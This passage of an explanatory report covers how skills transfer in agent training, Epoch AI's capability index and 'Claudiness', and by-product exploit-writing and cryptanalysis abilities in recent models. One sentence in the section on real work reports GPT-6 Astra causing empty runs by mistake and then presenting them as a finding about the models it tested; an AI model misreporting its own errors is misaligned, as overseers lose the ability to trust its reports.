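Xi and colleagues attribute the loss in the third row to the interface. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and they think the agent came to depend on that list, which WebShop does not supply in the same way. But the smaller model improved in WebShop after the same training, from 15.3 to 28.4, so dependence on the list cannot be the whole explanation. Their error analysis is also relevant to the idea that agents learn general habits, such as keeping track of what they have found. In WebShop, lost or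 contradictory information caused 4.3% of failures among agents trained there and 21.9% among agents trained elsewhere.

Skills seem to transfer better between tasks with similar structure. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained a small model in six social settings, and the two largest gains outside the trained setting came from training on one kind of price negotiation and testing on another. Training on arranging calendars lowered scores in one of those negotiations and in job interviews.

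Larger models may handle a new interface better. In the coding study described above, Mehta and colleagues trained a trillion-parameter model in one simple harness, and it also improved in two harnesses not used in training. One of these gains, on Terminal-Bench 2.1, is relative to a score measured by another organisation, so differences in set-up may account for part of it.

Training can also teach an agent how to learn an interface. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, gave an agent a series of tasks in the same environment and let it write itself a note between tasks. In one game the agent had to cross a frozen lake using buttons A, B, C and D, whose directions changed with each new environment, so it had to discover them and write them down. Training raised success on the first task from about 18% to 45%, and on the fourth from 28% to 76%. The researchers report that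 the skill showed potential to carry over to other kinds of environment. They designed those environments to reward note-taking, and ordinary work may reward it less consistently.

### Demanding environments

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) looked for properties of a training environment that predict how well an agent will do in other environments. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one environment at a time, using WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (a science laboratory) and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes).

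Training usually made the agent worse outside the environment it trained in, where 16 of 18 scores fell below the starting model's. The team's "generalization" therefore mostly means losing less. Agents trained in SciWorld and Sokoban lost the least, and those trained in ALFWorld lost the most.

The team suggests two reasons. The first is information richness, the amount of text an agent must read to know its situation, which averaged about 3,100 characters in Sokoban and 1,600 in ALFWorld. The second is planning complexity, estimated from the average number of steps, which was 44.0 in Sokoban and 33.9 in WebShop. Every failed attempt counted as the maximum of 50 steps. Realism mattered little, since Sokoban is an abstract puzzle and ALFWorld imitates a home. With only four environments and two explanations, many other patterns would fit equally well, and the researchers call this part of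 their evidence indicative.

Their follow-up experiment is stronger because it changed one property and kept the task the same. In about half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the agent read. Their reported scores imply that combined success outside the trained environment rose by between 6% and 33% in all six comparisons. Even so, 14 of the 15 individual scores remained below the starting model's.

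The starting model also had a large effect. Some agents had first imitated recordings from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld. After Sokoban training, their WebShop success fell by 11%, compared with 56% for agents that had not imitated the recordings. The recordings did not include Sokoban, though, and after WebShop training the agents that had imitated them lost 36% of their Sokoban success, while the others lost none.

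Both teams tested how ALFWorld training affects performance on WebShop, and they got opposite results. Xi and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model gained 5.7 points, while Liu, Guan and colleagues' prepared model lost 7.8. Predicting transfer therefore requires knowing which model is being trained as well as the properties of the environment.

### A worked transfer ratio

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseGym CORECRAFT*, trained GLM 4.6, an open-weight model, in a simulated customer-support job at a fictional seller of computer parts. The agent had 23 tools for looking up and changing records. Another model marked each answer against an expert's checklist, and the reward was the share of items met. After the agent went through the training tasks once, its pass rate on held-out support tasks rose from 25.37% to 36.76%, a gain of 11.39 points. The transfer ratio for each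 test outside this simulated job is the gain on that test divided by 11.39.

| Benchmark | Before | After | Gain (points) | Transfer ratio | Earlier failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out support tasks | 25.4% | 36.8% | 11.4 | – | 15% |
| BFCL Parallel | 91.0% | 95.5% | 4.5 | 0.40 | 50% |
| BFCL Simple | 91.5% | 93.5% | 2.0 | 0.18 | 24% |
| τ²-Bench Retail | 68.7% | 76.1% | 7.4 | 0.65 | 24% |
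| Toolathlon | 18.8% | 25.6% | 6.8 | 0.60 | 8% |

The BFCL tests check whether a model sends correct commands to other software, one at a time or several at once. τ²-Bench Retail simulates customer service in a shop. The abstract gives the results for all of these except BFCL Simple, which has the lowest ratio.

The ratio counts a point on one benchmark as equal to a point on another. BFCL Parallel started at 91%, so it could gain at most 9 points and its ratio could not exceed 0.79. If we instead measure the share of earlier failures that training removed, BFCL Parallel rises from third place to first and Toolathlon falls from second place to last. Neither is the correct measure, because nobody has put these tests on a common scale of difficulty.

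The ratio also doesn't account for how different the new task is from the training. τ²-Bench Retail is customer service for a shop, like the training, so a high ratio is unsurprising. Toolathlon is a better test because it includes running servers and marking coursework. Over three runs, the share of Toolathlon tasks that the model solved at least once rose by 5.6 points, while the share it solved every time rose by 8.3, from 9.3% to 17.6%. Much of the gain was therefore greater reliability on tasks the model could already solve some of the time. The team trained only once and did not compare their environment with a simpler one, so the experiment cannot show that the environment's realism caused the transfer.

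A small denominator can make the ratio meaningless. Huan and colleagues use a similar index, based on gains relative to starting scores and expressed as a percentage. One of their supervised models scored +741.5 for transfer to other reasoning tasks, compared with +79.6 for the RL model. That supervised model had barely improved at maths and had become worse at two of the four other tests, coding and medical questions. Nearly all of its index came from a planning test on which the starting model had scored 10.7.

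### Which untrained abilities to expect

The abilities most likely to appear without training are those a model already shows occasionally. Before training, a developer could look for them by giving the model 64 or more attempts at tasks outside the training plan. If the model solves a task once or twice, RL on other tasks may make it succeed routinely. This test would not catch every such ability, because Cheng and colleagues' larger model went beyond what its untrained version could do even with many attempts.

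Untrained abilities that share a procedure with the training should improve first, as searching carried over between trivia and shopping. Abilities that depend on rare knowledge, or on an interface with strict rules and little feedback, should improve late or not at all. Some abilities will get worse, and a developer who tests only the trained skills will miss these losses and any unplanned gains.

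Leading assistants are much larger models, trained across many subjects and largely on their own attempts. All three factors favour transfer, so ratios from small models in a single text world probably understate how far skills transfer in these assistants.

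## Whether models have one general ability or many separate ones

Leading AI models tend to get better at many things at once. When Google released Gemini 3, for example, it published a table in which the model led on nineteen varied benchmarks. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research group Epoch AI, considers whether this happens because one underlying ability drives all the scores or because developers work on many separate abilities at the same time.

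If one general ability determines all of a model's scores, a developer who improves its programming also improves its chemistry, whether or not they want to. If the abilities are separate, the model is less likely to gain a dangerous skill unless someone trains it for that skill or a similar one.

### How an index turns many scores into one number

Averaging a model's benchmark scores would be a poor way to rank it. Testers rarely run every model on the same benchmarks, and a score of 60% means more on a hard benchmark than on an easy one. The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with this by estimating how hard each benchmark is. Its formula, which the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* explains in detail, is:

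expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. With α set to 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A model one unit below should score 27%, and a model two units above should score 88%.

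Epoch AI chooses the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores at once. If models that do well elsewhere score badly on one benchmark, the fit gives that benchmark a high difficulty. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark scores for each model and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Those two numbers are arbitrary, so they don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

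In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on Epoch AI's index, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A three-point gap may not mean much. In November, Epoch AI changed its statistical method, partly to better estimate the index's uncertainty (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*).

The formula gives each model a single C, so it assumes a general ability and is not evidence that one exists. A highly specialised model may get a low index score even if it is very good in its own field.

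### Finding the main pattern in a table of scores

Principal component analysis is a way to check how much one number leaves out. It looks for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between models, and then for further sums that account for what remains. Here are four invented models, with scores in percent:

| Model | Office agent | Science | Maths | Average |
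|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 35 | 30 | 35 |
| B | 40 | 45 | 50 | 45 |
| C | 50 | 55 | 60 | 55 |
| D | 70 | 65 | 60 | 65 |

The average on each benchmark is 50. The total variation, which is the sum of each score's squared distance from 50, is 1,700. Replacing every score with its model's average leaves the science scores unchanged but changes each of the eight agent and maths scores by 5, so the squared errors add up to 200. One number per model therefore accounts for 1,500 of the 1,700, or 88%. No other weighted sum of the three benchmarks accounts for more, so the first principal component in this table is the average.

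The second component is the agent score minus the maths score, which is +10 for models A and D and −10 for B and C. It accounts for the remaining 12% of the variance. It reflects how a model's two scores compare and ignores their overall level, which is why the weakest and strongest models get the same value.

Noise in real scores also produces small components. Researchers can run the same analysis on random numbers and keep only the components that are larger than the random ones.

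### One large component and "Claudiness"

In Epoch AI's data, the first component accounted for about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, so a high value means doing well across the board. The second component was much smaller, and only borderline distinguishable from noise. These benchmarks had the largest weights in it:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Weight |
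|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Simulated jobs in a software firm | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operate a computer desktop | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operate a computer desktop | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Build factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| VideoMME | Answer questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predict simple physics from pictures | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level maths | −0.26 |

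A model with a high value on this component is better at agent tasks, and worse at vision and maths, than its general level would predict. The five highest models were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the analyst named the component "Claudiness". The five lowest were all OpenAI models, including both the small GPT-4o mini and the much stronger GPT-5, so the component also separates the two companies' models.

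Many models had no score on some benchmarks, and Epoch filled these gaps with estimates from the most similar cases. Filling them this way assumes some of the regularity that the analysis then finds.

A separate analysis by Epoch AI avoids that problem by comparing benchmarks in pairs, using only models tested on both. It measures rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as maths and coding, and 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category. Epoch's method notes swap the last two figures and give the number of benchmarks as 15, while its summary gives 17. The summary's version of the two swapped figures is more plausible, since similar benchmarks should rank models more similarly.

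Scores on different benchmarks agree partly because the comparison includes both old and new models. Almost any test will rank a 2025 model above a 2019 one, so benchmarks that cover many years of models correlate strongly whatever they measure.

### The deep and contingent readings

Epoch calls its two explanations deep and contingent. In a deep world, a single ability governs how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, and all a developer can do is raise it. In a contingent world, improving each ability takes completely unrelated work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do everything.

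There are historical examples of both narrow and general systems. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was better than any human at Go but could do nothing else. Language models that had only learned to predict the next word of web text, however, soon beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

Benchmark scores cannot settle the question, because the invented table above could come from either a deep or a contingent world. In a deep world, model D has more of the one general ability. In a contingent world, its developer has more money and has paid for agent, science and maths training separately. In both worlds, the scores rise together and the average accounts for 88% of the variation.

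Epoch treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent reading, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths as a by-product. Epoch thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training environments may be stronger evidence, since developers would have less reason to buy them in a deep world, where skills transfer well. Even in that world, developers might buy them if they were the cheapest way to raise general ability.

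Epoch proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and has not leaked into training, then checking whether scores on it follow the general component. They should if models have one general ability. But outsiders don't know what models were trained on, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also tend to get more attention, which biases the choice of tests.

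According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, against 27.6% for Fable 5.1. It improved even on robot tasks that Anthropic had never explicitly trained it to do. This looks like a general ability, although training on related tasks could also explain it.

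Other scores in the same report suggest that models have more than one ability. GPT-6 Astra beat Gemini 4 Carbon on a programming benchmark, 65.5% to 61.2%, but lost to it on a benchmark of business workflows, 41.4% to 53.9%. If there were only one ability, the same model should lead on both, apart from noise.

Training experiments are a more direct test. The transfer ratio would be well above zero in every subject in a deep world, and close to zero in a contingent one. The small experiments described above produced ratios from −0.84 to 1.24, so skills in those models were neither fully shared nor fully separate. Only the developers of leading models can run this test at full scale.

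### How stable the general component is

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied methods from research on human intelligence to AI models released between 2019 and 2025. On five benchmarks that 19 models had all taken, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. After Krakauer removed the general improvement over time, the first component still accounted for 77%, so it does not only reflect newer models being better.

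The share also depends on which benchmarks are used. Krakauer's figures imply 93% for four benchmarks, 90% for five and about 62% for six, although only nine models had scores on all six. Ilić and Gignac's earlier study of 591 models and 12 benchmarks found about 66%. Epoch's "about half" came from a more varied set of benchmarks, which fits this pattern, but the studies also processed their scores differently.

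Krakauer mainly argues that the general component has weakened over time. On the five benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released over the next six months. On four benchmarks, the share fell to 64% for models released from September 2024 onward, but there were only four of these. Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation, as developers adopted different designs, trained models to reason at length and tuned some for code.

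A simpler possible explanation for the fall is that scores rose, from an average of 59% in the first group of seven to 80% in the second. As models approach the top of a benchmark, their scores bunch together, and chance differences make up more of the remaining variation. This would shrink the general component even if no developer had specialised. Krakauer notes that benchmarks become worse at separating models in this way, but does not test whether this explains the fall.

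Krakauer also removed the general component and found that most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as a sign that models gain one skill at the expense of another, but the negative correlations are partly a result of arithmetic. Once a model's general level is removed, its remaining scores must roughly cancel out, so five evenly weighted benchmarks will have an average correlation of about −0.25 whatever the models are like. In the invented table, model D is unusually good at agent tasks for its level, yet no other model beats it at maths. There is better evidence that particular skills cluster together. Competition maths and hard science questions were positively correlated (+0.59), as were school arithmetic and short programs (+0.53).

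In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) questions whether the dominant factor is an ability at all. In results from a public leaderboard, the factor appeared to be mostly a stand-in for model size (the number of weights). Kearns then built a statistical model in which size affects several capabilities, which in turn affect the scores. It fitted the data better than standard factor analysis, which ignores size, and predicted scores on unfamiliar tests better than an established method based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size.

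A model's size is not a general ability, even if increasing it improves several capabilities together. This distinction may matter little for spillover, because a developer who makes a model bigger still can't choose to improve only one of those capabilities. The possibility that capabilities improve together only because of how models are built becomes more important when developers stop relying on size and train models on particular skills.

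### Whether the index has a meaningful scale

Even if a single number captured all of a model's abilities, it might only rank models, without showing how far apart they are. According to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, no existing measure of AI has units that represent equal amounts of ability, as degrees Celsius do for temperature.

For the Epoch index, the problem comes from the S-shaped curve. In the earlier example, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two because the index uses a logistic function. Another curve could fit the scores about as well and give different distances. The index also assumes that the curve has the same basic shape for every benchmark, only shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the scores still rank the models, but the distances between them are no longer meaningful.

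Benchmark designers make this worse by aiming new tests at tasks that current models do poorly. If new benchmarks covered increasingly narrow ranges of ability, a slowdown in AI progress could look like steady growth.

Epoch AI says that absolute values of its index mean nothing alone, but that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. It adds that other measures may not rise at the same rate as the index. When the index launched, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can handle, so steady gains on the index corresponded to exponential growth in time horizon.

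This objection has little effect on the ranking of models, and a different curve would leave the broad trend much the same. It is more serious for claims about how fast AI is improving. It also makes the index a doubtful way to fix the transfer ratio, because converting both gains into index units would put them on a common scale that depends on the choice of curve.

### Index scores and real work

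Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart describe the October 2026 round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, researching data centres and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace, roughly the context a new employee would get, and one attempt per task without human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. Their index scores were also close, at 166 and 169.

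No model reliably met Epoch's quality standards in October. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others. Again, none met the standard for employees, not even the two at the top of the index.

The matching October scores are consistent with a single ability, but two models are too few to test the idea. A model can evidently lead the index and still fall short of what an employer needs, which suggests that Epoch's work requires something the benchmarks measure poorly. The comparison is rough because one attempt at a small number of tasks gives an imprecise average, and Epoch's staff judged the work by one organisation's standards.

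The October failures suggest that the benchmarks may miss poor judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that required judgement. Benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to mark, so a model's judgement can improve a great deal while its score on the index rises only a little.

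## Abilities that appeared in security, cryptography and biology

Computer security is the field where a leading developer has most clearly said that a dangerous skill came as a by-product. The evidence comes from the kind of models behind current assistants, whereas most of the training experiments above used small open models. But developers disclose little about how they train these models, so it is hard to tell spillover from deliberate training. The same problem affects the evidence from cryptography and biology, where models now match experts on some tasks.

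### From finding flaws to exploiting them

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working attack that uses it. Finding flaws and exploiting them take different skills, since many flaws only crash the program. In March 2026, Anthropic thought its model Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

Carlini and colleagues used Mythos Preview to repeat an earlier experiment on the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the engine and then tried several hundred times to build exploits for them, succeeding twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and made partial progress another 29 times. The tests ran the engine without the sandbox that separates it from the rest of the computer in a real browser, so a success was only one part of a break-in.

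The team also ran the models on software from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source programs by feeding them many random inputs and watching for crashes. Each model had one run at each of roughly 7,000 places where a program accepts input. The researchers graded the worst crash from each run on a scale from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, full control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 between 150 and 175 times, tier 2 about 100 times and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5, all in fully updated software.

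A model may remember the published answer to a known flaw, so the team also looked for flaws that nobody had reported. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash the machine. The search took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 in total and turned up several dozen other findings. Security contractors checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. But software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws when Anthropic published, and the company withheld details of the rest, so outsiders could not check most of the claims.

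Carlini and colleagues say that the same improvements made the model better at both repairing and exploiting flaws. This is plausible, because both tasks require working out exactly how a program goes wrong, but Carlini and colleagues offer no experiment to support it.

Benchmarks built mainly by university researchers gave similar results. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws, since fixed, in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. It divides the work of building an exploit into 16 steps and checks each one automatically. Mythos Preview reached the last step, running code of its own choosing, on 21 flaws. No other model reached it on any flaw in the same harness. ExploitGym gives a model two hours to exploit each of 898 known flaws. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6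 in 15. Including exploits that used a different flaw, the totals were 226 and 36. Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks, and ExploitBench's creators then verified the results.

### Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview rather than relying on Anthropic's measurements. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag problems, which require breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete a problem at that level before April 2025.

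A capture-the-flag problem tests one skill at a time, whereas a real attack involves dozens of steps on many machines. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with planted weaknesses. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed to finish "Cooling Tower", a range imitating an industrial control system.

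AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* quotes the institute as saying that the model had now completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10. Versions of a model with the same name can therefore have quite different abilities, and a test of an early version may understate the abilities of the one users eventually receive.

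The ranges are easier to attack than real targets in some ways. No staff watch for intruders, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and it starts inside the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say how the model would fare against well-defended ones. It expected scores to improve with more computing, because they were still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt.

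These tests fit the idea that long tasks teach general habits, because finishing a cyber range takes much the same habits as a long office task. However, they do not show where the skill came from.

### How large the jump was

Critics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several benchmarks and its release had not led to disaster. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index, adapting the method behind Epoch's general index. On the security index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

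Epoch AI thinks the disagreement had two causes. Some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others used benchmarks on which both models were near the maximum score. Newer, harder benchmarks, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, separated the two models.

Most of the fifteen benchmarks measure exploitation, and the evidence of a jump in finding flaws is much weaker. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations, including companies that had early access to Mythos Preview, were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The increase could reflect a better model, or it could reflect more searching, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model to search for flaws. The startup AISLE says some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognising a flaw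 may be easier than finding it unprompted.

The most direct evidence against a large jump comes from curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had already run several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four that were not real. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than the earlier tools. However, curl is a single, unusually clean project, so there may have been little left to find. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better.

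A model could jump ahead of the trend because its developer trained it on security tasks or because it improved at everything, so being ahead of it does not show which happened. On Anthropic's own index of general capability, Mythos 5 departed from the historical trend about as much as Mythos Preview had. This fits a broad improvement but does not rule out some security training as well.

### A model kept away from security tasks

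Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, gives better evidence because the company says it did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 attributes any security skill to general improvements. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a newsletter article, says the company intentionally left cybersecurity tasks out of training. Anthropic compared Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and with Mythos 5, the June model with some safeguards lifted.

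| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Gap closed by Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, any crash | 61.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 97% |
| Firefox, at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox, complete exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |
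| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

The last column gives the gain from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 as a share of the gain from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. For complete exploits in Firefox, for example, that share is (52.4 − 8.8) ÷ (88.4 − 8.8), or 55%. CyScenarioBench, made by the security company Irregular, tests whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage attack. The OSS-Fuzz test here used about 830 entry points, compared with 7,000 in the earlier one, and the Firefox test gave each model 250 attempts.

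The table uses 61.5% for Opus 4.8 on the first OSS-Fuzz row, the figure in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5. The Opus 5 card gives 38.5%, which is probably the share of targets on which Opus 4.8 failed, since the two figures add up to exactly 100%. Using 38.5% would make the share of the gap closed 99%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at causing crashes but fell well short of it on most tests of turning flaws into complete exploits. It still improved greatly at exploitation. On Firefox, it built 131 working exploits in 250 attempts, compared with 22 for Opus 4.8. If Anthropic's description of the training is right, this is a large spillover into a skill the company was trying not to teach.

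The remaining gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 depends on the test. On ExploitBench, Opus 5 completed an average of 10.1 of the 16 steps and Mythos 5 completed 10.8. On ExploitGym, Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 when each model had two hours, although each model also judged whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw. Sonnet 5, another recent Anthropic model, did worse than Opus 4.8 on two tests. It built no complete exploits on ExploitBench and solved 3.3% of the CyScenarioBench challenges.

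AISI found even less difference between the two models. An early version of Opus 5 finished "The Last Ones" in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 of 10 for Mythos 5. On "Doing Life", a newer range with basic defences such as antivirus software on every machine, Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, the furthest of any model so far, but completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. Neither model finished "Cooling Tower". AISI judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small networks with weak security.

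The two sets of results may differ because the ranges contain weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. Using these weaknesses probably takes more planning and persistence than original exploit writing, so a model with strong general working habits could do well, but writing a browser engine exploit depends more on rare technical knowledge. If this is right, security follows the pattern of the small training experiments, in which skills spread most easily to tasks that share a procedure with the training.

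Opus 5's results are further evidence against a single general ability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that the model set new records on coding and knowledge-work benchmarks but remained behind Mythos 5 on security.

### Why the comparison is not a controlled experiment

Anthropic has not said what security training Mythos 5 received, so nobody outside the company can confirm the obvious explanation for the gap, which is that Mythos 5 had security training and Opus 5 did not. Its system card mentions public and private data, synthetic data from other models and "substantial post-training", which may or may not include security tasks. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article on the release, lists the model's size, design, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

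Anthropic's statements about Mythos Preview make it less likely, if anything, that Opus 5 did worse because it lacked security training. The company said that it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview for its security skills either, yet that model built working exploits in 70.8% of the Firefox attempts, against 52.4% for Opus 5. If "not explicitly" and "not deliberately" mean the same thing, missing security training cannot explain the gap. But Mythos Preview's coding tasks may still have included security problems, and Anthropic may have removed these for Opus 5.

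Other differences could produce the gap. Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, and may be a smaller model. *Claude Opus 5*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, attributes only part of the shortfall to the missing security training. Opus 5 may also have had an advantage. Its training data runs to May 2026, after Mozilla had fixed the Firefox flaws, so the data may include public descriptions of some of them.

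A controlled experiment would train two copies of a model, giving only one of them security tasks to practise, and repeat the training several times to see how much results vary by chance. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 differ in an unknown number of ways, so comparing them can show that a model without deliberate security training reached a high level, but not how much such training would have added.

A developer's description of its own training also deserves some caution. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* notes that Anthropic described Opus 5's weaker exploit writing as deliberate. The company also used it to help justify looser safeguards, which let everyone ask Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code but still block exploit writing. Anthropic therefore had an interest in the gap being real. AISI, which is outside the company, also found a gap, though a smaller one.

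Strong security skills have since appeared elsewhere. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Anthropic invites security teams to apply for access to the advanced security abilities of Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (*Claude Mythos 5.2*). The two companies reached this level within months of each other, which suggests that the ability comes from general progress, but both may also have trained for it.

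### Cryptography

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Mythos Preview had found weaknesses in the mathematics of cryptographic methods. Security flaws usually come from mistakes in a program's code, but a mathematical flaw in a cryptographic method affects every program that uses the method, however carefully the program was written.

The main result was an attack that Mythos Preview found on HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which prove that a message or website is authentic. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard designed to resist quantum computers, and it had withstood two years of expert review. The attack roughly halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest keys, it cuts the expected number of operations needed from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, and nobody had yet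 deployed HAWK.

Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Several copies of the model worked together, exchanging messages. One copy rejected the key idea too early, and another took it up and made it work. Their human supervisor had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly advised on organising the work.

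The second result was a faster attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used method for encrypting data with a shared key. Full AES-128 scrambles data in 10 rounds, and the attack works on a 7-round version. It is between 200 and 800 times faster than the best earlier attack, but it is still impractical because the attacker would need the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ messages of their choosing.

At first, the model would not seriously attempt the AES problem, on the grounds that the method was too well studied to offer anything new. The researcher told it that models tend to give up on such problems and need prompting, and later sent a few messages telling it to look for hard, original findings. The model produced the main idea three days after the last of these messages. Anyone who had stopped after the first runs would have mistaken its failure to try for a lack of ability. Tests for unexpected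 abilities are especially prone to this error, since testers who don't expect an ability may also give up too early.

Outsiders can check the HAWK result far more easily than the AES one. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can run the HAWK attack against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result can't be tested this way because it claims only that an impractical attack is somewhat faster. Anthropic says two of its researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in a method the model developed in a week.

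Anthropic presents both results as an extension of its models' ability to do research mathematics. It has not reported whether Mythos Preview practised cryptography problems in training, and the model had access to the published literature while it worked. The results show that a general-purpose assistant can do original work in a specialised and sensitive field, but they are weaker evidence of spillover than Opus 5's security scores.

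In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, and they withheld their methods. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, did not affect the new US standards for quantum-resistant cryptography and were unrelated to Anthropic's recent work on HAWK's branch of cryptography. Both companies plan to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

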